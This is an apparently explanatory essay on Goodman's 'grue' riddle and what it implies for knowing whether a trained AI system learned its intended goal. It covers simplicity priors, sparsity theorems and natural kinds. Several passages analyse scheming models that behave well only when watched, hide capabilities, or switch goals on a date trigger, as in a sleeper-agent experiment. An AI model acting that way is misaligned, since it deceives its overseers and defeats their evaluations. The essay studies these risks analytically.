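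The article does not mention Goodman, though its second function is a switching goal. It summarizes for a general audience a longer paper in the journal *AI & Society*, in which Arvan uses the new riddle by name and reaches a stronger conclusion. Arvan argues there that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because infinitely more misaligned functions than aligned ones fit any body of evidence.

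January 1, 2026 has passed, and no model gained power over humanity at midnight. If the second function depends only on the date, any model that was in use that night and kept telling the truth has refuted it. If it requires both the date and the power, its condition can no longer be met, and following it is now equivalent to always being honest. But replacing 2026 with 2027 creates a new rival that fits all the behavior so far.

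When a possible switching date passes without a switch, the probabilities change, even though infinitely many later dates remain. Suppose that the developers in the worked example divide the switching goal's 0.1 among possible dates, with half of it on January 1, 2026, a quarter on the same day in 2027, an eighth on the same day in 2028, and so on forever. If the first date passes without a switch, each later date becomes slightly more probable, but the total probability of the switching goal falls from 0.1 to about 0.05.

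Nobody can avoid such choices by giving every date the same probability, because infinitely many equal nonzero probabilities, however small, add up to more than 1. Someone who thinks misalignment is very probable may well be right, but needs a reason other than the number of misaligned functions that fit the data.

### Bridges, medicines and police officers

Arvan's shorter conclusion, that nobody can reliably know which function a model has learned, depends on inferring "no research can tell" from "equally consistent with the data". That inference is far too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), reasoning from evidence in general is fallible because many hypotheses usually remain logically compatible with everything anyone knows. But fallible reasoning can still be reliable, since otherwise nobody would know anything about the future.

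A bridge's fifty-year record of carrying traffic fits both "it will hold under normal loads" and "it will hold under normal loads until next March and then fall down". A drug's record of safety in every trial fits both "safe" and "safe until 2030". A pharmacist's record of honesty fits both "honest" and "honest until the first chance to steal a million dollars unseen". If equal consistency with the data made knowledge impossible, engineers, doctors and employers could not know that a bridge, a drug or a pharmacist was reliable, just as researchers could not know an AI system's goals.

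The problem extends to Arvan's own remedy. The behavior of police officers who have enforced the law so far fits both "enforce the law" and "enforce the law until the first of the month". Penalties that have deterred people so far also fit the hypothesis that they will stop deterring anyone tomorrow. Arvan evidently thinks societies still manage people adequately, so he must accept that some inductions from a finite record are good enough to act on. He then needs to explain why inductions about language models are not. The pair of functions doesn't explain this, because anyone can write a similar pair for a police officer.

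The objection defeats a proof of impossibility but gives no reason to trust any particular model. When engineers dismiss the hypothesis that a bridge will fall in March after fifty years of carrying traffic, they rely on more than those fifty years. They know a great deal about steel and have records of thousands of other bridges, including some that fell. They take the possibility of a sudden change seriously when they know of a mechanism for it, as with metal that turns brittle below a certain temperature. A developer who has only the training record of one network is in a much weaker position.

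### A system that knows when someone is watching

Arvan's article also contains part of a better argument. Unlike an emerald, a model with its own goals might have a reason to influence what people believe about it, because hiding a goal that its developers would object to is often the best way to achieve it. Arvan points out that language models can already tell when researchers are testing them and sometimes conceal what they can do.

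No known mechanism would make emeralds found after 2040 blue, and midnight on January 1, 2026 is an equally arbitrary time for a model to start lying. But a schemer would have a reason to start lying once its developers can no longer stop it, so a goal that switches at that point may deserve a much higher prior than one that switches on a randomly chosen date.

It also undermines the way people generalize from samples. *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* (Thorn and Schurz 2024) describes two conditions under which such generalizations are reliable for ordinary properties like being green. The sample must be random, and the things' properties must not depend on which of them are sampled. The paper also discusses a related test, which the philosopher Frank Jackson proposed in 1975, of whether each thing in the sample would still have had the property if it had not been sampled.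 The green stones in the gemologist's notebook would still have been green if nobody had examined them, but they would have been bleen instead of grue.

Thorn and Schurz discuss emeralds, but the test applies directly to AI systems. A schemer that behaved well while developers were observing it might have behaved badly if they had not been. So for a schemer, "behaves well" fails Jackson's test just as "grue" does, even though it is an ordinary predicate that mentions no date. The sample isn't random either, since developers choose the training situations and leave out those too dangerous to stage.

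A perfect record could count against the intended goal. Sprenger retells an example by the statistician I. J. Good in which an instance of a generalization makes it less probable. In the example, the world contains either 100 black ravens and no others, or 1,000 black ravens and one that is not black, along with a million other objects in both cases. An object picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world as in the first, so finding one is evidence that *not* all ravens are black. Similarly, if an honest system slips once in a thousand episodes and a careful schemer never does, a run of 1,000 perfect episodes is about 2.7 times as probable from the schemer.

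This problem arises only if a model has a hidden goal, can recognize when developers are watching, and is skilled enough to act on both. Researchers can look for evidence of each, so the problem does not restore the claim that research can never tell what a model's goals are. Institutions already have ways of dealing with strategic people. A bank that suspects its cashiers behave well only for the auditor can send the auditor unannounced, and developers can try to build tests that a model cannot tell apart from ordinary use. But a bank can let a cashier handle real money and still limit the loss, while developers have no comparably safe way to give a model real power over humanity and see what it does, which is the situation that most worries Arvan.

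## Whether simplicity favors the intended goal

A clean training record does not change the prior odds between the intended goal and its rivals. Anyone who expects the intended goal therefore needs a reason to give it a higher prior, and the usual reason is simplicity. Occam's razor is the principle that the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is the most likely to be true. Most people immediately apply it to the emeralds and reject "grue" because it includes a date that nothing in the gemologist's notebook requires. To find out whether the same principle favors the intended goal of an AI system, we need a way to measure how simple a goal is.

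### Counting bits

The usual measure is length. Choose a language, write each hypothesis in it as briefly as possible, and count the bits (zeros and ones) in the result. In a universal language, one that can express any program a computer could run, this length is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity. The name honors the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, treat it as the measure that a formal version of Occam's razor needs. If *L*(*h*) is the length of hypothesis *h*, the simplicity prior is

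P(*h*) ∝ 2^(−*L*(*h*)),

so each extra bit halves the prior. The formula has a natural interpretation. Someone who writes programs by flipping a coin for every bit will produce a particular ten-bit program once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts.

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff built a general method of prediction on this idea in 1964. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formula. The prior probability P(*x*) of a string of symbols *x* is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output starts with *x*, and the probability that the symbol *a* comes next after *x* is P(*xa*) / P(*x*). In a language like ours, a thousand greens followed by another green has a shorter program than a thousand greens followed by a blue, so the method predicts green.

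Suppose the shortest description of the intended goal takes 10 bits, a natural proxy takes 6, and a switching goal takes 25. The figures are invented, but their order is plausible because the switching goal has to include the intended goal, a condition and a second goal, while the proxy "go right" doesn't have to describe a coin.

| Goal | Length in bits | Weight, 2^(−length) | Probability, if these are the only candidates |
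|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proxy | 6 | 1/64 | 0.94 |
| Intended goal | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.06 |
| Switching goal | 25 | 1/33,554,432 | 0.000002 |

Simplicity favors the intended goal over the switching goal by 32,768 (2¹⁵) to 1, but it favors the proxy over the intended goal by 16 (2⁴) to 1. A perfect training record doesn't change either ratio.

Developers can distinguish the proxy from the intended goal by testing the system on levels with a randomly placed coin. If "go right" gets such a coin as often as the crude right-moving program did, a system that gets five coins in a row multiplies the odds of the intended goal against the proxy by 19, which just outweighs the proxy's advantage of 16 to 1. No test before the switch can distinguish the switching goal from the intended goal, but simplicity already favors the intended goal in that case. Simplicity and testing therefore complement each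 other quite well, provided the simplicity prior is right.

Comparing the intended goal with a single switching goal overstates its advantage, though, because there are many switching goals. Suppose that each one's description consists of a three-bit marker for "switch", the ten bits of the intended goal, and then an ending that gives a condition and a second goal, which takes 12 bits in the example. A computer can tell where a description ends only if no complete description is the beginning of another, and under that rule the weights of all the possible endings add up to at most 1. All the switching goals built on the intended goal can therefore have a combined weight of up to 2⁻³, or one eighth, of the intended goal's, while the single one in the example has only 1/32,768.

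### The choice of language

Occam's razor is the obvious reply to Goodman's riddle about "grue" and "bleen", and Goodman's answer is that which hypotheses are simple depends on the language (Aaronson describes the exchange in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, 2011). His answer also applies when simplicity is measured in bits. Imagine a programming language whose basic vocabulary includes the switching goal from the table and its mirror image, which starts as the second goal and turns into the intended one. In that language, the switching goal might take 10 bits and the intended goal 25, so the same prior would favor the switching goal by 32,768 to 1.

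The standard defense is a theorem that Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. The **invariance theorem** states that for any two universal languages *A* and *B* there is a constant *c* such that, for every hypothesis *h*,

|*L*_A(*h*) − *L*_B(*h*)| ≤ *c*.

The proof uses an interpreter for *B* written in *A*, that is, a program in *A* that runs programs written in *B*. Putting this interpreter in front of a program in *B* gives a program in *A* that does the same thing, so an object's shortest program in *A* is longer than its shortest program in *B* by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with *A* and *B* swapped, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of Lisp and Python, whose measures of complexity can differ by at most a fixed number of bits,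 whatever is being described.

Kolmogorov expected the constant *c* for reasonable languages to be in the hundreds of bits rather than the tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). A few hundred bits hardly matter when describing a long book, but the gaps in the table are only 15 and 4 bits. If *c* is 300, the theorem allows the intended goal to be anything from 325 bits shorter than the switching goal to 310 bits longer.

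Aaronson thinks the constant makes grue a "small-*n* effect", which matters less as learning problems get larger. Someone whose language has only "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" and "blue" once and reuse the definitions, so the added length doesn't grow with the hypothesis. This is correct, but it doesn't help with choosing between two particular goals. If the definitions take 15 bits, the intended goal is 15 bits longer than the switching goal, however long it is. Those 15 bits are a negligible share of a ten-million-bit goal, but the prior odds depend on the absolute difference in length, so they still favor the switching goal by 32,768 to 1. Aaronson grants that vocabulary could matter to a prediction about emeralds and that complexity theory does not solve the riddle.

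Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, some universal language gives them whatever relative lengths we like. The designer of a language can do this because a language is only a rule that matches strings of bits to hypotheses, and a finite number of them can be matched by hand. No finite amount of data prevents this. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why this is consistent with the well-known result that learners who use different languages come to agree with enough data. That result applies when we fix two languages first and then let the data grow, in which case the average complexity per symbol converges. If we fix the data first and then choose the languages, the gap between them "can be literally anything".

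Requiring a natural language, meaning one with a short interpreter, doesn't settle which language to use. The interpreter must also be written in some language, and every language is the simplest by its own measure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the requirement just moves the choice to the language of the interpreter.

Unlike a gemologist, a neural network has an architecture and learning algorithm that determine which rules are easy for it to represent, so in effect it comes with a language. But developers can't work out from the idea of simplicity alone whether that language is closer to English or to the grue speakers' language, so they have to find out by experiment.

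### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show why an algorithm can't simply follow the data without favoring some language. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which someone predicts, on each of three mornings, whether their oatmeal will be tasty, using only what it was like on the previous days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for making the predictions. Each rule gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in the remaining one. Averaged over the 8 histories, a rule that expects tomorrow's breakfast to be like today's does as well as a rule that expects the opposite.

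*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example that looks more like Goodman's. Let *f* be an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. A learner observes that *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11, and wants to know *f*(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit the observations, and they split evenly among the nineteen possible values of *f*(0). The natural guess is *f*(*x*) = *x*, which gives 0. But *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) fits just as well and, in arithmetic that wraps around at 19, gives 9. The extra term is zero at every observed point, much as the date in "grue" makes no difference to any entry in the notebook.

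Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this because the average gives every possible history the same weight. Under equal weights, the next breakfast has an even chance of being tasty however many breakfasts someone has eaten, so using them amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept that assumption, and they think Wolpert, rather than his critics, has to justify the weights. They do accept the weaker claim that for any algorithm whose only input is data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. No algorithm of this sort is universal, so each one needs an inductive bias.

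Their second, more encouraging conclusion is that many standard algorithms can be justified relative to a model, which is a set of hypotheses or a prior that the user supplies along with the data. A Bayesian learner, for example, needs a prior to start. If the prior expresses what developers really believe, then by their own standards Bayes' rule is the best way to use the data, and a rule that picks the hypothesis Bayes' rule ranks last is worse. But this doesn't justify the prior itself, and a grue speaker who uses Bayes' rule has the same kind of justification.

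So it may still be probable that a trained system has the intended goal. But the theorems imply that, if it is, this is partly because of what the algorithm or its designers contributed beyond the data.

There is an argument for short descriptions that doesn't assume the truth is simple. Suppose a learner has a list of *N* hypotheses, one of which is right, and checks them against random samples. A hypothesis that is wrong in more than a fraction *ε* of cases has less than a (1 − *ε*)^*m* chance of fitting *m* samples by luck. If the list is short, probably none of the bad hypotheses will be so lucky. In the version that Aaronson presents, which goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984,

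*m* = (1/*ε*) ln(*N*/*δ*)

samples are enough to bring the chance of a lucky bad hypothesis down to *δ*. With *ε* and *δ* both at 1%, a list of all 1,024 ten-bit hypotheses needs about 1,150 samples, and a list of all 25-bit hypotheses needs about 2,200. Sterkenburg calls an argument from this theory an "honest epistemic justification" of Occam's razor, in a passage that *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes.

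The guarantee holds for any short list of hypotheses, including one written by grue speakers. In the example with nineteen numbers, *f*(*x*) = *x* belongs to a family of 361 functions, and its odd-looking competitor belongs to a different family of 361. The guarantee also covers only the training distribution. Aaronson regards this as the theory's most serious drawback, and it makes the guarantee useless for ruling out rival goals.

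### Rules that use few features

Aaronson returned to the problem fifteen years later. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) starts with a network that learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. By chance, the top-left pixel is red in every training photo. The network then gets a photo in which that pixel is yellow. Nobody expects it to start calling cats dogs, but the theory of the 1980s can't explain why it shouldn't. Let *x* be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let *y* be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The developers want the network to learn *x*, but it might have learned *x* XOR *y*, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. This rule gives the right answer whenever the pixel is red and the wrong answer whenever it is yellow. A network can represent the two rules almost equally easily.

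They propose counting features instead of bits. A rule is ***k*-sparse** if it depends on at most *k* of a case's features. In their model of grue, every case has two features, the time *t* and a number *e* that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire, and the learner has to output 1 for green and 0 for blue. (They use the common variant of the riddle in which a grue object is green before some time *T* and blue afterwards.) The green rule outputs *e*, so it needs only one feature. The grue rule outputs *e* before *T* and 1 − *e* afterwards, so it needs both. A learner that considers only 1-sparse rules therefore can't learn the grue rule.

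Their main result, Theorem 3, concerns a *k*-sparse true rule *f* and a learner that considers only *k*-sparse rules. Let *n* be the number of features, and let *d* be the VC-dimension of the rules available for any *k* features, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. If the learner has enough random training samples, a number that grows roughly in proportion to (*d* + *k* log *n*)/*ε*, then with high probability every *k*-sparse rule *h* that fits all the samples is wrong in at most a fraction *ε* of cases, both on the training distribution and on any new distribution that agrees with it on the features that *f* or *h* uses. The new distribution may differ in any way on the other features.

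The proof takes three steps:

1. By the older theory, a rule that fits this many samples is probably wrong in at most a fraction *ε* of cases from the training distribution. The term *k* log *n* is the price of not knowing in advance which *k* features matter.
2. Whether *h* and *f* disagree about a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses.
3. If those features occur in the same combinations, with the same frequencies, in the new distribution, then *h* and *f* disagree exactly as often there as in training.

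This is progress because the theorem can cover cases that had probability zero in training, such as a photo with a yellow corner. But the theorem depends on two assumptions, and both matter for Goodman's riddle.

The first is that somebody has supplied the features in advance. Grue speakers would describe each stone by the time and by a feature that equals *e* before *T* and 1 − *e* afterwards. With those features, defining grue takes one feature and defining green takes two. Aaronson and colleagues accept this, and reply that experience comes to us already divided into features, such as sights and sounds. That may be true of people, but a photo reaches a network as pixels, and the rule for telling cats from dogs uses thousands of them. A limit on the number of features that allows that rule would hardly exclude the same rule with one more pixel. Sparsity rules out *x* XOR *y* only if something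 close to "cat or dog" is already among the features.

They also prove a version that depends less on the choice of features. It counts how many weighted sums of features a rule needs, and rotating the coordinates does not change that number. But the number alone does not exclude grue. For example, the sum *e* + year/10,000 is 1.2026 for an emerald in 2026 and 0.2026 for a sapphire that year. If the switch comes in 2030, the grue rule answers "green" when this sum is at least 0.2030 and less than 1.2030. The green rule also uses one sum, answering "green" when *e* is at least 1. Ranking the green rule as simpler therefore requires a further assumption that a single cutoff is simpler than a range.

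The second assumption is that training and deployment agree on every feature that either the true rule *or the learned rule* uses. Agreement on the true rule's features is not enough. Suppose that the true rule is *x*₁ and that *x*₂ is 0 throughout training. A learner that considers 2-sparse rules may settle on *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, which fits the training data perfectly. If *x*₂ is always 1 in deployment, this rule is wrong every time, even though training and deployment agree on *x*₁. Developers who want to rely on the theorem therefore need to know which features their system has learned to use, and they can't infer this from perfect performance in training.

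An experiment with US census data illustrates how extra features can make a model less accurate on a different population. Aaronson and colleagues trained simple models to predict whether people in California earn more than $50,000, then tested them on people in Texas. The data had 711 columns. Models that used about 100 of them had the highest average accuracy in Texas, at 86.8%. Models that used about 700 averaged 77.3% there, although they were slightly more accurate than the sparser ones on new people from California, so testing only in California would not have revealed the problem. Using fewer columns did not always help, since models with 8 columns averaged 81.7% in Texas. The researchers present the result as an association, because they compared the two states one column at a time and never verified the theorem's assumption.

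### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a harder case than the yellow pixel. Suppose, as a simplification, that the coin's location is one feature and the wall's location is another. "Go to the coin" and "go to the wall" then use one feature each, so both rules are 1-sparse and sparsity gives no reason to prefer the intended one. Counting bits may be worse, since it favored the proxy by 16 to 1 in the worked example.

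The guarantee doesn't apply either. If the true rule uses the coin and the learned rule uses the wall, the theorem requires the test levels to have the same combinations of coin and wall locations as the training levels. In training the coin was always next to the wall, but the test separates them. Even if the coin and the wall each appeared in every location as often as in training, the guarantee wouldn't apply, because the combinations would still be new.

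The theorem does cover a change that neither rule responds to, such as new wallpaper. A network that has learned to go to the wall, and uses no other features, will still go there when the wallpaper changes, and will still get the coin as long as the coin stays next to the wall.

A more general version, Theorem 4, explains why a few distinguishing levels can help. It replaces exact agreement with a ratio *r*. Any event that involves the relevant features and is common enough to matter in deployment must have had at least *r* times that probability in training, and the number of samples the learner needs grows by a factor of roughly 1/*r*. Suppose that 2% of training levels and all deployment levels have a randomly placed coin. Then *r* is at least 0.02, and the theorem applies again with about fifty times as many samples. This only roughly explains why 2% was enough for Langosco and colleagues,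 because the theorem still assumes that the learned rule fits every sample, including the rare ones, while real training often stops before that, and because CoinRun is a game rather than a sorting task. The method works only because the developers have supplied cases that separate the goals instead of relying on simplicity to do so.

### The hope for a general theory

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that theories like these rely on hand-made assumptions that the theories can't justify, and that explaining how general-purpose AI systems generalize will take a universal theory of induction. They acknowledge the problem of language, pointing out that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, so "simplicity" can mean whatever anyone prefers. Past success can't justify a bias either, because predicting which biases will keep succeeding is itself an induction, and the no-free-lunch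 theorems apply to it too.

They therefore replace simplicity with accessibility. Their learner is Solomonoff's method running on a computer that can look things up in a store, *q*, which contains all the information the learner has. A program counts as short if it is short *given q*. For instance, the text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of bits to write out, but someone who has a copy needs only a few words to identify it. Likewise, if the store contains Python, the learner can use it while adding almost nothing to the length of its programs, whatever language the computer started with.

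The main theorem measures predictions by log loss. After each outcome, a predictor pays −log₂ of the probability it gave to that outcome, which is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess and 15 bits for something it gave one chance in 32,768. If *M* is the universal learner with access to *q*, and *p* is any other predictor, then for all data *x*

loss of *M* on *x* − loss of *p* on *x* ≤ information about *x* that *p* contains and *q* lacks + a constant.

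A program containing next year's sports results could beat *M* by a wide margin, but nobody can write that program today. A second theorem shows that no short program can create such information from nothing. The universal learner may predict badly, but no predictor that people could realistically build from the same information would do much better in total.

It is less clear that this answers Goodman. Grue speakers have their own store of information, full of books about grue emeralds, and the theorem is equally true for them. Suppose their learner gives odds of 32,768 to 1 on the grue hypothesis. When the first emerald examined after *t* turns out to be green, the learner loses 15 bits, drops the grue hypothesis, and predicts as well as anyone from then on. The loss is trivial when averaged over a million emeralds, but all of it comes from the one prediction Goodman asked about.

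One wrong prediction does a gemologist little harm, but people who have put a system in charge of a power grid may not get to make a second prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar distinction between predicting and acting. A change of language adds only a constant number of errors to Solomonoff's predictions. No such result holds for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose its actions, and a bad choice of language can have drastic consequences for it.

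Sterkenburg's more basic objection is that the long-run success of Solomonoff's method is no evidence for Occam's razor. The method succeeds because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and so never rules out the true one. It doesn't need to give shorter hypotheses more weight to do this.

Universal induction also cannot be run on a computer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computer program can learn every computable pattern. Given any program that predicts a string of zeros and ones, make each next symbol one that the program rates no more likely than the other. The resulting string follows a computable pattern, but the program never learns it. Any working approximation to universal induction will therefore fail to learn some computable patterns, and Sterkenburg thinks researchers would do better to study the particular biases of the algorithms they have.

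Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their learner is incomputable and offer it as an ideal that real systems may approximate. They describe the evidence that neural networks do this as preliminary. Their account still changes how we should think about the 10 bits and the 6 bits. They suggest that, for a model already trained on a large body of text, *q* may include that text or what the model has retained of it. "Answer the user honestly" would take a very long program on a computer with nothing stored, but perhaps only a few bits on one that holds much of what people have written about honesty. People have also written a great deal about flattery, so the program for "tell the user what they want to hear" gets shorter too. The theory does not determine which program is shorter for a given model.

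## Natural kinds and shared concepts

Measures of simplicity depend on a language, and simplicity alone doesn't determine which language to use. Some philosophers appeal instead to real similarities, arguing that green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, and that good inductions rely on such resemblances. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects real similarities and so supports prediction. Chemical elements are the usual example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* notes that philosophers take the existence of such kinds to justify scientific inferences. If some goals are also more natural than others, and learning algorithms tend to arrive at the natural ones, developers may have a reason to expect a system to learn the goal they intended.

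### Similarity and survival

The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the idea its modern form in his essay *Natural Kinds* (1969). He tied projectible predicates to kinds, and kinds to similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. Nobody could learn this sense of similarity entirely from experience, because learning already requires it. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without such a tendency, it would treat every new shape as equally similar to the circle.

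Quine explained the match between this innate sense and the world by natural selection, since ancestors who grouped things badly made bad predictions and left fewer descendants. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that the animal sense of similarity later gives way to standards from scientific theory. For example, biologists group whales with cows even though whales look like fish.

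This explanation has a gap, because all our ancestors lived before *t*. A creature that expected emeralds to be grue would have made the same predictions as its neighbors and left as many descendants. So better predictions can't be the reason selection favored "green." The reason may be that detecting grue requires tracking the date as well as seeing color, and the extra machinery takes energy to build and run. Similarly, the way a network is built might favor one goal over another even when both get the same training score.

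### Lewis on natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) counted every class of things as a property, however miscellaneous. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so shared properties alone can't explain resemblance. Lewis therefore singled out a minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties bear on what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees, so "metallic" can be fairly natural without being one of the basic properties of physics.

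Lewis later proposed that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. This would give the simplicity prior a privileged language that depends on the world rather than on a programmer's choice. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* reports an objection by Theodore Sider: "green" and "grue" may both have only infinitely long definitions in terms of basic physics, in which case neither would count as more natural. Nobody has the finished physics that would supply the vocabulary, and there is no obvious reason why a definition that is short in the terms of physics would also be short in the terms a neural network uses.

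Philosophers disagree about how naturalness bears on induction, even for emeralds. The same encyclopedia entry discusses the proposal that rational people give natural hypotheses higher priors, and raises jade as a problem for it. In the nineteenth century the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that the word "jade" covers two different minerals, so being jade is less natural than being turquoise. The proposal seems to imply that even before Damour, people should have generalized more cautiously about jade than about turquoise, though they had no reason to suspect that jade was two minerals.

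Shamik Dasgupta applies Goodman's trick to naturalness itself. He invents a feature called "graturalness", which grue has to a higher degree than green, and asks why anyone should care about naturalness instead. If the answer is that natural properties make for similarity, he replies that gratural ones make for "grimilarity". Dasgupta was arguing against the idea that truths about natural properties are more worth knowing, but a grue speaker could use the same reply to defend a prediction.

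Lewis also applied naturalness to desires, which makes the idea more relevant to the goals of a trained system. Suppose someone's behavior fits a basic desire for a long life. It also fits a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis held that an interpreter should attribute the first desire.

Lewis thought the presumption that desires have natural contents was part of what it is for a state to be a desire for one thing rather than another, and that contrary facts about the person could defeat it. He explicitly denied that it was a psychological discovery about what people happen to desire. Developers would like to apply this presumption to AI systems, but it only provides a default description of a system. It isn't evidence that training tends to produce systems that keep acting on the natural goal when the situation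 changes.

### Convex regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a more concrete test in 1990. He represented each thing as a point in a space whose dimensions are qualities, such as hue, size or temperature, so that similar things lie close together. A property is a region of this space, and Gärdenfors called it natural only if the region is **convex**, which means that whenever two points lie in the region, everything between them does too.

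This excludes grue. Suppose we describe each stone by the wavelength of its color and the year in which someone first examines it. Suppose also that green covers 520 to 560 nanometers, blue covers 450 to 490, and *t* is the start of 2040. A stone of 530 nanometers, first examined in 2030, is grue, and so is a stone of 470 nanometers, first examined in 2050. A stone of 500 nanometers, first examined in 2040, lies halfway between them. It is neither green nor blue, so it isn't grue, and the region for grue is not convex. The region for green is convex because it is a straight band that continues past 2040.

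Convexity is also related to how learners generalize. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) explains that a learner that stores a typical example of each category, and assigns every new case to the nearest one, automatically divides the space into convex regions. The paper also presents a way to measure the convexity of the regions that neural networks form.

Grue speakers will object to the choice of dimensions. If one axis runs from grue to bleen instead of from green to blue, the band for green breaks at 2040, and the band for grue doesn't. Gärdenfors can answer that human perception has no such axis, but then his test describes human perception, and grue speakers can still ask why nature should follow it. *Conceptual Spaces* (2024) concludes that Gärdenfors's account justifies reasoning only by its instrumental success, and that a more robust notion of naturalness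 would help. Lewis's account offers such a notion.

### What instruments can measure

In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) tries to break the symmetry by asking what people can measure directly. A single direct measurement gives one value with a margin of error, such as 20 ± 1 °C, and never a choice of values, such as "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C".

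Suppose a gemologist examines a green emerald for the first time very close to *t*, using a clock that may be off by a minute. In ordinary terms, the result is one unbroken range, green and within a minute of *t*. In grue terms, that range splits in two, because the stone is grue if the examination came just before *t* and bleen if it came just after. A grue speaker can report one larger range that covers both pieces, which loses accuracy, or report only one piece, which exaggerates the precision of the clock. The remaining option is to detect grue directly, without a colorimeter and a clock, but an instrument that did so would require new physics with at least one more measurable quantity, and so a more complicated theory.

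Scorzato uses this to repair the idea of simplicity. Anyone can shorten a theory by inventing a symbol, Ξ, such that the whole theory reads "Ξ = 0". But in general nobody can measure Ξ directly with a single unbroken margin of error. He therefore defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation among those that are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. This definition usually rules out the invented formulation, and with it the freedom to make any hypothesis short by choosing a suitable language.

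He says that convexity alone would be both too strict and too lax. It would exclude the wave function of a quark, which nobody can measure, and it would allow a crude rule with a long list of exceptions, as long as every term in the list was convex. So he also takes complexity into account. He aims only to describe which theories scientists accept. He doesn't claim that those theories are more likely to be true, which is the claim a developer would need to predict what a system will do next year.

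The argument from clocks is also weaker for a language model than for a gemologist. In Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment, the model could read the year in its prompt, and a written year has no margin of error that could span the switch date. Scorzato's second objection to grue is that nobody can classify a green stone if the date of its first examination wasn't recorded. This objection still has some force, since many prompts don't mention a date.

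### From emeralds to goals

Suppose that one of these accounts succeeds for emeralds. Developers who want to conclude that a system probably has the intended goal still need three premises:

1. The intended goal is itself natural.
2. The system's concepts match ours, so that a goal that is natural for us is natural for it.
3. No rival goal is as natural as the intended one.

The first holds for some goals, and "get the coin" seems to be one of them. Lewis compares his cat Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that follows a few steps behind him. Bruce is a far better candidate for a word to refer to, because density and chemical composition change abruptly at his boundary. A coin in a video game has a similarly sharp boundary.

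It is less clear whether "be honest" is a natural goal. The plain version, asserting only what one believes, is quite unified. But developers usually want a version with exceptions, so that a model can write fiction, play a role when a user asks it to, and perhaps help plan a surprise party. They may set this out in a model spec, which Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* describes as containing rules, default behaviors and guidance on trade-offs. Scorzato considers this structure, a general rule with a list of exceptions, implausible in a scientific theory. If algorithms favor natural goals, they may favor a blunter or looser honesty than the developers intended.

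"Do what the user would approve of" is a worse candidate for a natural kind. Like "jade", it covers at least two things: what the user would say on seeing the result, and what the user would say after learning everything relevant about it. It also need not be convex, since a user might approve of a holiday in Lisbon or in Athens but not of one at the midpoint, which is in the sea. "Would approve" also describes a hypothetical situation, and Goodman held that judging such claims raises essentially the same problem as induction, because both require deciding which generalizations to extend beyond the observed cases. The riddle therefore arises within the goal itself, because a system with this goal has to project the user's past approvals onto new cases, and those approvals fit many patterns.

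### Whether networks share our concepts

In 2021, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the **natural abstraction hypothesis**, which attributes shared concepts to the structure of the world. For example, in a tank of gas, the exact positions of the molecules in one corner have almost no predictable effect on anything far away. Only a short summary, such as the temperature and pressure, matters at a distance. Wentworth conjectured that most systems have such summaries, that human concepts largely correspond to them, and that a wide variety of learners will find the same summaries because these are useful for prediction. This would give Quine's sense of similarity a basis that doesn't depend on human ancestry.

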